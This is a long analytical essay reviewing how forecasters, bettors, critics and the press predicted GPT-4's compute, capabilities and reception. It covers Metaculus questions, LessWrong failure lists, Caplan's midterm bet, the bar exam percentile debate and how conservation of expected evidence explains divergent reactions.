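The recorded median on Tamay's Metaculus question about GPT-4's compute was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The question ran from January 2022 to October 2023, so the median may reflect the leaks rather than how well outsiders could predict the compute without them.

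Barnett's question on the same quantity was open from 29 November 2022 to 1 January 2025. Its final median, from 24 forecasters, was 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the other question's. Forecasters had longer to update their answers on this question, but the most likely explanation for the lower median is that most of them entered a number before the release and never updated it, perhaps because they realized that OpenAI would not disclose the answer. If so, this median is a better record than the other question's of what people expected before the release.

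The distribution for Barnett's question also resembles McAleese's. In a version of the question saved in December 2024, with 21 forecasters, the middle half of the forecast ran from 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for McAleese. Epoch AI's estimate is more than twice the top of the question's range, and would be at roughly the 90th percentile if the forecast were normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The two forecasts may not be independent, since McAleese wrote that a Twitter thread by Barnett had partly inspired his essay.

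Both comparisons use an estimate as the outcome. Taken literally, Epoch AI's 31-fold margin of error is wide enough that the true compute could be below McAleese's median, which would mean GPT-4 used less compute than the forecast, not more. The leaked hardware figures make that unlikely, but they come from the same kind of secondhand reporting.

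## Predictions of what GPT-4 would fail to do

Besides forecasting GPT-4's scores, people predicted specific tasks that it would fail. Of eight such predictions made on LessWrong with a stated confidence, three were wrong and two were more or less right. Nobody properly tested the other three.

### Eight predictions from LessWrong

The forum had two discussions about what GPT-4 would fail to do, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* in 2021 and *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* in August 2022. Some participants came back after the release to report results, often from Bing's chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4.

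| GPT-4 will not be able to ... | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| reverse a short string of text | 65% | failed |
| state today's date | 90%, then 80% | failed |
| explain the strategy of an altered form of chess | 70% | failed |
| identify figures drawn in keyboard characters | about 85% | mostly held |
| write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | held |
| learn a new board game as well as an average person | 90% | never properly tested |
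| reliably count how often a word occurs, beyond single digits | over 60% | never properly tested |
| beat an average Go program half the time (2021) | 95% | never properly tested |

The forecaster who chose string reversal had seen GPT-3 garble an 80-character sentence. Five days before the release, they again gave a 65% chance that GPT-4 would fail on strings of about that length. GPT-4 then correctly reversed a 76-character sentence. Bing made two mistakes on the same sentence for one person but got every prompt right for another. The forecaster called the prediction "a miss". These few attempts show that GPT-4 could do the task but not that it could do it consistently.

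One forecaster was 90% confident that GPT-4 would be unable to give the current date, and lowered this to 80% after someone pointed out that Google's LaMDA model could already look things up online. The prediction failed because OpenAI put the date in the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. The forecaster conceded, although the model still could not work out the date on its own.

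In the altered chess, where a pawn can move up to six squares on its first move, GPT-4 had to make a specific, non-obvious point about the new strategy and give a reason for it. Bing, in its "creative" mode, answered that pawns would reach the far side and promote much more easily, so a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way would be a large advantage. That appears to meet the standard, since one of the forecaster's sample answers was also about easy promotion. But GPT-3 had also given a decent answer once someone added examples of bad answers to the prompt, so the task may have been possible before GPT-4.

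The forecaster estimated GPT-4's success rate at recognizing ASCII art at "very very roughly" 20%. It recognized some of the simplest pictures and almost none of the complex ones. This was better than the forecaster had expected, but most people would still say that GPT-4 couldn't do the task. The forecaster first reported the result as "40/50" by mistake, then corrected it.

One forecaster predicted that GPT-4 would not reliably write limericks that rhyme and scan, and later judged the prediction correct. They thought one of Bing's limericks rhymed and scanned well enough, but some from their own trials did not.

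The forecaster predicted that GPT-4 would be unable to count words, but made an exception for single-digit counts. GPT-4 correctly counted five occurrences of the word "all" in a sentence about lice and mice. That result falls within the exception, so it does not count as another failed prediction.

A fair test of the board-game prediction would need an unfamiliar game about as complex as chess and a group of people learning it under the same conditions. The closest anyone came was a puzzle with four pebbles on a two-by-two grid. Each player removes one pebble or two neighboring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 said that the first player could always win. Someone later posted a new answer to show that GPT-4 "solves it fine now", but that answer was also wrong. The second player can always win, which the person checking GPT-4's work had missed. If the first player takes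 one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, leaving two that can't be taken together. If the first player takes two, the second takes the other two. GPT-4 also followed the rules of the word game Wordle but played poorly. These trials suggest, but don't prove, that the board-game prediction would have held.

The original confidences for the five predictions with a verdict add up to 3.9, so about four should have held, but only two did. If the five were independent and the stated probabilities were sound, a result this bad would happen about 7% of the time. This is modest evidence that these forecasters underestimated GPT-4, and it depends heavily on how the date prediction is scored. Counting that prediction as correct, because the model got the answer from its instructions, raises the figure to about 30%.

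### The Monty Fall puzzle

Forecasters also expected too much of GPT-4. One of Manifold's most popular markets about the model was on whether it would solve the "Monty Fall" problem, a variation on the Monty Hall game show puzzle.

In the original Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch. You should switch, because switching wins two times in three. In the variation, the host doesn't know where the car is. He trips and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. The later market *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?* preserves the variation's wording.

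The accident changes the odds. If the car is behind door 2, a host who knows where the car is has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others and picks door 3 only half the time. Seeing door 3 open therefore makes door 2 twice as likely as door 1. A host who trips is equally likely to hit door 3 in both cases, so the two remaining doors are equally likely and switching gains nothing.

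Traders grew steadily more confident until GPT-4's release that it would answer this question correctly, but it failed. People who repeated the question reported results such as zero correct answers in seven tries and zero in ten.

The traders had some evidence for their optimism. Bing had answered correctly in its "precise" mode, and many assumed that GPT-4 would be more capable than Bing. But GPT-4 failed, even though Bing ran on the same underlying model. The results may have differed because Microsoft gave the model different instructions.

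GPT-4 seems to have answered the familiar Monty Hall puzzle instead of the Monty Fall variant it was given. It also failed a version in which the player knows that the car is always behind door 1, unless the prompt told it to think step by step. One person got the right answer to Monty Fall on every try by asking GPT-4 whether it was sure and counting only the second reply, but traders had bet on the first reply. Traders on the successor market were confident again, at one point giving GPT-5 a 91% chance of success.

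### Marcus and nostalgebraist

The best-known skeptical predictions came from the scientist and author Gary Marcus. Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day, expected the model to be hugely impressive and to eclipse ChatGPT. He then made seven "dark predictions":

1. It would still make stupid errors that were hard to anticipate.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable.
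3. Fluent falsehoods would still be common and easy to induce.
4. Other programs could not reliably use its output.
5. It would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks.
6. Getting such systems to follow human values would remain unsolved.
7. Artificial general intelligence, when it came, would need more than larger language models.

Marcus's first three predictions, and his fifth and sixth, fit GPT-4 well. On falsehoods, OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-4 was still wrong about a third of the time on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy. The fourth prediction is debatable because Microsoft had connected GPT-4 to a search engine before the launch, and whether this counts depends on how much reliability Marcus had in mind. The seventh was about later decades.

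After the release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little that nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures. He called this "a step backwards for science". Marcus (2025) wrote that the predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024 as well, apart from the seventh, which was still pending. He had also reissued the list in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, admitting at the end that he had taken the old essay, replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines.

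Marcus offered this as proof that he had been right, but the predictions were barely specific to GPT-4. They had no probabilities or thresholds, and a model could improve a great deal while still making "a significant number" of errors. In 2022, Marcus had proposed a bet that he and his co-author Ernest Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Scott Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected the same. Alexander argued that the next version of a model usually fixes the particular mistakes that critics found in the last one.

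On that narrower question, the evidence favors Alexander. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered prompts that Marcus had used to trip up earlier models. Readers suspected that OpenAI had trained on those examples, but someone who reworded a couple of them found that GPT-4 did just as well. The result is also consistent with Marcus's second prediction, that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from earlier tests but still stumble in longer and more complex situations.

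In *gpt-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". For at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, such as marketing copy, and in roughly the same amounts. The blogger argued that nobody knew how to use these models well, and compared OpenAI to a company that sells nuclear reactors controlled by thousands of unlabeled knobs and leaves customers to find out what the knobs do. If people understood how to get the most out of GPT-3, nostalgebraist argued, it would be more useful than GPT-4 was going to be.

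According to a postscript, either the prediction or OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024 would come true, but not both. Revenue did grow dramatically, so the prediction failed by this test. The test was loose, however, because it counted money from individual ChatGPT subscribers, while the prediction was about businesses. The prediction was more accurate about how GPT-4 would be used. The post's examples of something fundamentally new were an AI that wrote good, publishable novels or did everything expected of a junior software engineer, and GPT-4 did neither in its first year.

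### Caplan's midterm

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labor economics course, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan (2023) argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Matthew Barnett, who wrote several of the Metaculus questions above, $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan does the grading.

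GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the same midterm. Its 73 points would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. By that timeline, the A came about six years early. He didn't concede, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave him about a 7% chance of winning.

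Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, ran the exam separately and gave GPT-4 66 points, trying to be as strict as Caplan. His total differs from Caplan's by only 7 points, but the differences on individual questions add up to 31. This is partly because GPT-4 changed its answers between runs, such as answering "false" in one and "true" in the other to a question about whether a selfish student should stay in school. The two men also graded similar answers differently. GPT-4 gave nearly the same explanation of how immigration raises productivity both times, but Caplan gave it 15 points out of 20 and Barnett gave it 9.

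Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers in its training data, though knowledgeable friends told him otherwise. He later tested it on a new exam from the fall of 2023. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. This makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the first result.

Caplan would have had no reason to be dismayed if he had tested GPT-4 on another professor's exam. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economist at the University of Rochester reported that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from a second-year course. An older ChatGPT had scored zero.

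### The bet against short timelines

Barnett had bet on rapid progress against Caplan, but nine months earlier he had been on the other side. In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a probability of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. People call such views "short timelines". Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered with a bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

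- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a single training run that used more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware worth $1 billion
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

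They offered even odds for the start of 2026. For 2030, they offered to risk $1 to win $3, so they needed only a 25% chance of being right to break even. One person took each bet. Critics replied that someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance had no reason to accept odds that required 75% confidence. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of a dangerous AI, so anyone who thought such an AI might be close should consider the milestones far more likely. Others pointed out that winnings are of little use after a catastrophe, and suggested that the skeptics pay first and collect later.

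Barnett's confidence fell after Minerva's result on MATH that summer. He put his chances of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points. In November he said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, but his partner Tamay Besiroglu did not concede until December.

GPT-4 had not clearly reached any of the milestones. It averaged above 80% on MMLU, but the bet required above 80% on every subject, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had met that requirement. He conceded because he now thought he would very likely lose, wanted to settle the matter, and believed any win would be on a technicality. His forecast was sound, because AI had passed both the MATH and the Olympiad thresholds by July 2025. Unless the fine print excludes one of those results, he would have lost before the first deadline.

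In a retrospective, Barnett attributed the outcome more to his choice of milestones than to GPT-4. He had assumed that MATH was difficult without reading the problems, and when he read them, he judged about 80% to be routine. APPS sometimes accepted incorrect programs. Training compute had been doubling every six months and, at that rate, would have reached the threshold in another three and a half years. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still considered a good choice.

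A commenter argued that Barnett should now accept short timelines, since the bet had been meant to test them. Barnett disagreed. His median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for one that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation, war and other delays could put many years between the two milestones.

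### Why such lists are weak baselines

The contributors chose the tasks, and the LessWrong question encouraged strange ones. Many involved individual letters or digits, which are awkward for a language model because it reads tokens, not single characters. One participant compared testing a model on such tasks to judging a bird for being bad at swimming. Someone could have been right about all of them and still been astonished by GPT-4's bar exam result, so the list reveals little about how capable people expected GPT-4 to be overall.

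The blogger nostalgebraist had thought of adding Morse code to the list of predicted failures, since no earlier GPT could read it, but saw no reason to think the ability would appear only after GPT-4. The order in which models learn skills has little to do with how hard those skills seem to people. GPT-3, for example, became a skilled translator before it could do fairly simple arithmetic. The blogger added that when enough people guess, some will be right by luck and look insightful afterwards.

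Whether GPT-4 succeeds at a task can also depend on the prompt. One participant predicted that it would be unable to multiply five-digit numbers and would get the middle digits wrong. When asked to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step, GPT-4 gave 167,461,605. The correct answer is 167,632,755, so only the five middle digits were wrong, as predicted. Another person then split the job into three prompts, which told GPT-4 to multiply one digit at a time, check each result, add the zeros, and sum the results two at a time. GPT-4 got the right answer, but the person had supplied the whole method of long multiplication. Someone in the 2021 discussion had already objected that "the right prompt" was "doing a lot of work".

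Some predictions were hard to judge even with the output available. One participant expected GPT-4 to miss an odd detail in a familiar kind of text, such as a cheerful café review that mentions in passing that the place is "entirely full of bees". GPT-4 wrote four more reviews, and only the first ignored the bees. The prediction was about the next review, so it was strictly correct, but others doubted that a person would have mentioned the bees either, since the line reads like a joke.

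The meaning of "GPT-4" also shifted. It could refer to the model itself, the model with ChatGPT's instructions, Bing, or a later version with tools that run code. In 2022 someone was more than 99% sure that GPT-4 would not run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer. Someone later replied that "even this one may have fallen", because a small version of Meta's LLaMA could do so. But LLaMA is a different model, and the prediction about GPT-4 was correct.

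People also tend to share results that support their views. Marcus wrote that readers kept sending him ChatGPT's blunders, while Caplan suspected AI enthusiasts of showing only its best output. Nobody tested most of the LessWrong predictions, and the ones people did test were often those that took only a minute to try.

A better record of predictions would fix the questions, answers and model version in advance, and ask everyone for a probability. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game along these lines. Players see a question and estimate the chance that GPT-4, as it was at launch, answered it correctly. Carlini made it partly because he had the impression that most people who spoke confidently about the limits of language models didn't know what current models could do. The game appeared in August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release, so it can measure how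 well people understood the model but not what they had expected of it beforehand.

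## Popular expectations and the reception in March 2023

GPT-4 was much smaller than rumored, but it could still have done everything people hoped for. It is hard to establish whether it did, because hardly anyone recorded what the public expected. Press coverage in the first weeks expressed more astonishment than disappointment. The most famous result, on the bar exam, looked much less impressive once a researcher compared GPT-4 with a different group of candidates.

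### What people said it would do

Most popular claims about GPT-4's abilities were too vague to check. The post that said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" did not name a task that could show this. Inquirer's *GPT-4 Is Coming*, published before the release, was more specific. It reported that some people hoped GPT-4 would answer with images, videos and music, while others feared an AI that could think and adapt by itself.

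In *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, Romero (2022) called GPT-4 possibly the most anticipated AI model in history and wrote that GPT-3's leap over GPT-2 had set unprecedented expectations for the next model.

The boldest expectation was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Kahn, Altman called it "sort of what's expected of us" in January 2023, describing other people's hopes. In *Rumor*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, daveshapautomator wrote that if GPT-4 really was going to be 500 times larger, AGI or superhuman intelligence would follow "within a few years", though the same user's calculations kept giving 2040 as the year when computers would match the human brain. Other participants replied that Altman had already denied the rumor. The thread also contains a prediction that the next model would "knock the socks off all of us" but still have trouble with long-term memory.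 Both predictions were that GPT-4 would be a large step towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than the one Altman described.

### What the polls asked

People also shared the graphic with the circles to make fun of it, so views and shares don't show how many people believed it. Even if each of the 5 million recorded views had come from a different American adult, those viewers would be only about 2% of American adults.

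A poll would be better evidence, but no pollster seems to have asked what people expected of GPT-4; they asked about ChatGPT or AI in general. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,000 American adults in late January and found that 33% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often expected AI to create more jobs, compared with 6% of those who never used them, so users' expectations are a poor guide to everyone else's. In February, 35% of Americans told Monmouth University (2023) that they had heard a lot about recent developments in AI.

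Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 10,701 American adults from 13 to 19 March, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on the second day of the poll. Only 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, 58% were familiar with it and 14% had used it. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) found a few days later that 62% knew little or nothing about it.

About four in ten American adults had not heard of ChatGPT in the week that GPT-4 came out, and few of them can have had any expectations of GPT-4. Claims that it disappointed the public can only apply to the minority who followed AI news, and mostly to those who posted about it.

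### The first weeks

Popli (2023), in *How GPT-4 Improved From ChatGPT So Far*, reported in *TIME* that within hours of GPT-4's release, developers were using it to design websites, create legal documents and make games. A columnist quoted in a BigDATAwire (2023) press roundup described a "dizzy and vertiginous feeling" and said that the longer he used such systems, the less convinced he became that anyone knew half of what was coming. The Batch, a newsletter for people who work in AI, reported "widespread excitement" in *GPT-4 Has Landed, AI Infers Talent, LLaMA Escapes into the Wild*.

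Bryan Caplan's reaction is more informative than these because he had already put his low expectations on record. After GPT-4 got an A on his midterm, he wrote, "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf." Aaronson, a computer scientist, quoted this in *On overexcitable children* and predicted that others would also change their minds, one at a time, when an AI did well on a task they had designed and cared about. If he was right, early opinions depended heavily on what each person happened to try.

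Some coverage made the results sound better than they were. The Batch, a newsletter, wrote that GPT-4 had achieved "between 80 and 100 percent" on tests including the bar exam. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, or about 75%. The newsletter apparently reported percentiles, which compare a candidate with other test takers, as percentages of points earned.

Other reactions were unenthusiastic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had written "Calm down people" on 1 January, and he repeated the advice after GPT-4's release. He expected valuable tools and a lot of damaging misuse, but no super-powerful AI soon. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, said it would be a long time before anyone wanted a GPT to run a nuclear power plant. Aaron Kalb of the software company Alation told Kahn that GPT-4 was probably fine for marketing copy that a person would check, but not for questions whose answers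 the user couldn't verify.

None of these critics was disappointed, because none had expected more. Brooks, for example, had predicted a modest advance and thought GPT-4 was one. Few people in the coverage, if any, had publicly expected AGI in March 2023 and then complained that it hadn't come. One Twitter user wrote that GPT-4 gave no good answers on any topic they knew well, but didn't say what they had hoped for.

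Some people had moved their hopes to the next model. On 27 March, Chen (2023) wrote on Twitter that some people at OpenAI believed GPT-5 would be AGI, though this was not the consensus there. Someone replied that if the whole world saw GPT-4, perhaps 20% would already call it AGI, and that GPT-5 might raise this to 50%. These numbers are guesses, but they show that even enthusiasts disagreed about whether AGI had already been reached.

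### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a Microsoft Research study, made the best-known argument that GPT-4 was already close to general intelligence. Sébastien Bubeck presented his team's findings in a March 2023 talk at MIT, which Newport, a computer scientist and writer, discussed a year later. Bubeck's conclusion depended on the definition of intelligence. If it means solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and reasoning about new things, he said, then "you have to call GPT-4 intelligent".

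Microsoft had an interest in this conclusion because it had struck a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January, according to Fortune (2023). But Bubeck also reported failures. His team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, so the 4 should become a 6. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. The team also asked for a poem whose last line repeated the words of its first line in reverse order. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

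Newport argued that these tasks all require looking ahead. The poem, for example, requires thinking about the last line while choosing the first. Other researchers found that GPT-4 also struggled with stacking blocks and scheduling shipments. Newport concluded that language models would never be able to plan, however large they became, because information passes through the network in only one direction. One of his readers objected that before producing each token, a model rereads everything it has written, so it can write out a plan and then follow it.

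The reader had the stronger argument. Systems built on language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which is hard to explain if such systems cannot plan. But Newport's examples are still good evidence about GPT-4 in 2023. He and Bubeck agreed on what it got wrong and disagreed mainly about how much those mistakes should count against calling it intelligent.

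### The bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day test that many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer writing tasks. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273.

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. With the best prompt, it got 50.3% right, compared with 68% for the average student and 25% for guessing. This exceeded what they had expected after two decades of work on related problems, and they thought it "quite possible" that a language model would pass the exam within 0 to 18 months. GPT-4 passed less than three months later, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2023), a blog by law professors, noted that the low end of the range had proved accurate. But Bommarito and Katz gave no probability, and theirs was not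 quite an outsiders' forecast because they based the range partly on anecdotes about GPT-4.

Bommarito, Katz and two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company, then tested GPT-4. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts, for a total of 297 points. OpenAI gave the score as 298 and said it was around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

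The percentile appeared only in a footnote of the researchers' first draft, but it made headlines, such as the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Some people were suspicious early on because half of the exam is writing, and GPT-4 had scored at the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, the same as GPT-3.5.

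The bar exam's designers don't publish percentiles, so percentile estimates rely on charts from other sources. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2023), Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, traced the 90th-percentile figure to Illinois charts for the February exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. In one recent year, 43% of Illinois candidates passed in February and 68% in July. Martínez also compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

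| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The two estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average about 288 points, only 10 below GPT-4's score. The third row includes the candidates who failed, and the fourth leaves them out. Under Martínez's assumptions, about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail by scoring below 270. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it beat 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%.

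The right row to use depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quoted Martínez as preferring a comparison with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to measure GPT-4 against actual lawyers. OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", so the July figure seems the fairest for judging it. Comparing GPT-4 with people who passed is less meaningful than it looks, because candidates gain almost nothing from scoring far above the pass mark.

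Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th-percentile estimate, telling Reuters it was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023). Neither reason addresses the objection that February's candidates are unusually weak.

Martínez also questioned the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result, 75.6%. The written score is less certain, because two of the paper's authors graded GPT-4's answers by comparing them with published examples of good ones. They had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Lawyers who graded samples without knowing which answers were GPT-4's gave the same or higher scores. If the written score was nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from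 the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half of the exam, but it would still have passed the exam easily.

### When the outcome changes

The bar exam result shows that reported outcomes, like forecasts, need dates. A February 2023 prediction that GPT-4 would reach the 80th percentile would have looked 10 points too low on release day. According to the July figure in Martínez's paper, posted on 18 May, the same prediction would have been 12 points too high, though GPT-4's answers had not changed. Some later papers, including *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), have adopted the lower figures.

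Human percentiles are especially easy to revise because they depend on who else took the test. The number of correct answers is more stable, but it also depends on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of Martínez's multiple-choice questions right when the prompt simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and a clear format. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

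Martínez's revision lowered GPT-4's rank, but the improvement over GPT-3.5 was still large. OpenAI had put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile, while Martínez estimated about the 2nd among first-time candidates. The jump between the two models was therefore about 60 percentile points by his figures, compared with 80 by OpenAI's.

### Size, ability and generality

On size, GPT-4 fell short of the hype by a factor of about 56, if the leaked parameter count is right.

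GPT-4's abilities fell short of a few concrete promises, but it is unproven that they fell short of the rest of the hype. The model could not produce images, video or music, as some people had hoped it would. The claim that it would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" is harder to judge. In a blind comparison run by OpenAI on 5,214 prompts, many of them from ChatGPT users, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts. That is a clear improvement, but on about three prompts in ten a typical user would have had no reason to be impressed. On a bar exam, however, GPT-3.5 failed badly and GPT-4 passed.

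The case that GPT-4 fell short of popular expectations is stronger for generality. OpenAI described it as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and its uneven exam results support this. In the semifinal of a national biology olympiad for high-school students, it scored at the 99th percentile or above. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for younger students, it scored 30 out of 150, the average score from blind guessing. Anyone who expected an AI about as capable as a person in all areas was wrong, though "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" did not claim that much. The evidence that many people expected this of GPT-4 consists mainly of Altman's remark and scattered posts, so the extent of the disappointment is unknown.

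## Why one release moves observers in opposite directions

GPT-4 could rightly have convinced one person that human-level AI was closer than they had thought and another that it was further away. Evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it differs from what the person expected, because anything they fully expected is already part of the belief. Expectations of GPT-4 varied. The model came out later than one crowd forecast had predicted and earlier than another had, scored higher on MMLU than the median forecasts, and was probably far smaller than rumored. If two people agree about what each possible result would mean but expected different results, the actual one can move their estimates in opposite directions.

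People disagreed in roughly this way within a day or so. Robert_AIZI (2023), in *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it*, a LessWrong post from 15 March, wrote that progress was "continuing without slowing". A commenter, hold_my_fish, disagreed and argued that OpenAI had taken one year to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and three to get to GPT-4, so at a constant pace the second step should have been about three times as large. To hold_my_fish it looked no larger than the first. Another commenter, gwern, thought GPT-4 looked like the obvious sequel that someone might have predicted in May 2020, not like three years of work by researchers he respected.

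### Conservation of expected evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave a popular name to a standard result in probability theory. A coherent observer's present belief equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its probability. For a hypothesis H and possible outcomes e:

P(H) = Σ P(H | e) P(e)

P(H | e) is the probability of H once e has happened. If exactly one of the outcomes e will happen, P(H) is the sum of P(H and e) over all the outcomes, and each P(H and e) equals P(H | e) × P(e). LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also gives the rule's standard names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

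The Reflection Principle in philosophy is a related idea. In the version in Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), people who fully trust their future judgment should roughly believe what they expect to believe later, allowing for anything they will have forgotten by then.

Yudkowsky illustrated the rule with witch trials. The priest Friedrich Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took both fear and a lack of fear as proof of a prisoner's guilt. They can't both be evidence of guilt. If every possible outcome would raise a belief, the belief was too low to begin with. Someone would make the same mistake about AI if they took a strong GPT-4 as a sign that AGI was near and a weak one as a sign that OpenAI was hiding something better.

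The rule lets people predict which way they will probably move. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives by some date and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, which puts the risk at 4%. They should expect an 80% chance that their estimate of the risk will rise by one percentage point and a 20% chance that it will fall by four, so the expected change is zero.

Under this rule, large increases in belief have to be unlikely. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about GPT-4 and the rule in May 2023, pointed out that nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their confidence in something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If a probability p has a chance q of growing to k times its size, those cases alone contribute q × k × p to the average future probability. That average must equal p, so q can be at most 1/k.

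Carlsmith worried about people who became more afraid of AI each time a new model impressed them. He argued that if they could foresee that GPT-5 would frighten them, they should be frightened already. But he didn't want people to stick to old estimates of the risk that they no longer believed. In his view, someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops".

### Two observers and one release

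Let H be the claim that human-level AI will arrive within 15 years. Suppose two observers agree that H would have a probability of 10% if a new model is a modest advance, 20% if it is a large one, and 60% if it is nearly human-level. One is a careful forecaster who expects a modest advance, and the other believes the hype. All the numbers are invented.

| Release | Belief in H afterwards | Forecaster's probability of this release | Change in forecaster's belief | Believer's probability of this release | Change in believer's belief |
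|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10% | 60% | −6 points | 5% | −37.5 points |
| Large | 20% | 35% | +4 points | 25% | −27.5 points |
| Nearly human-level | 60% | 5% | +44 points | 70% | +12.5 points |

The rule fixes where each of them starts:

- Forecaster: 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.16
- Believer: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.475

If the release is large, both end at 20%. The forecaster has moved up 4 points and the believer down 27.5, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They started 31.5 points apart and now agree. Someone who heard only that one was impressed and the other disappointed would probably guess that they had moved further apart.

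A release can exceed someone's expectations and still lower their belief, even if they didn't believe the hype. With these numbers, a large release lowers a person's belief whenever they think a nearly human-level model is more than a quarter as likely as a modest one. Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 60% to a modest release, 20% to a large one and 20% to a nearly human-level one. Their belief starts at 22%. A large release exceeds their median expectation of a modest one, but it lowers their belief to 20% because it also rules out a nearly human-level model.

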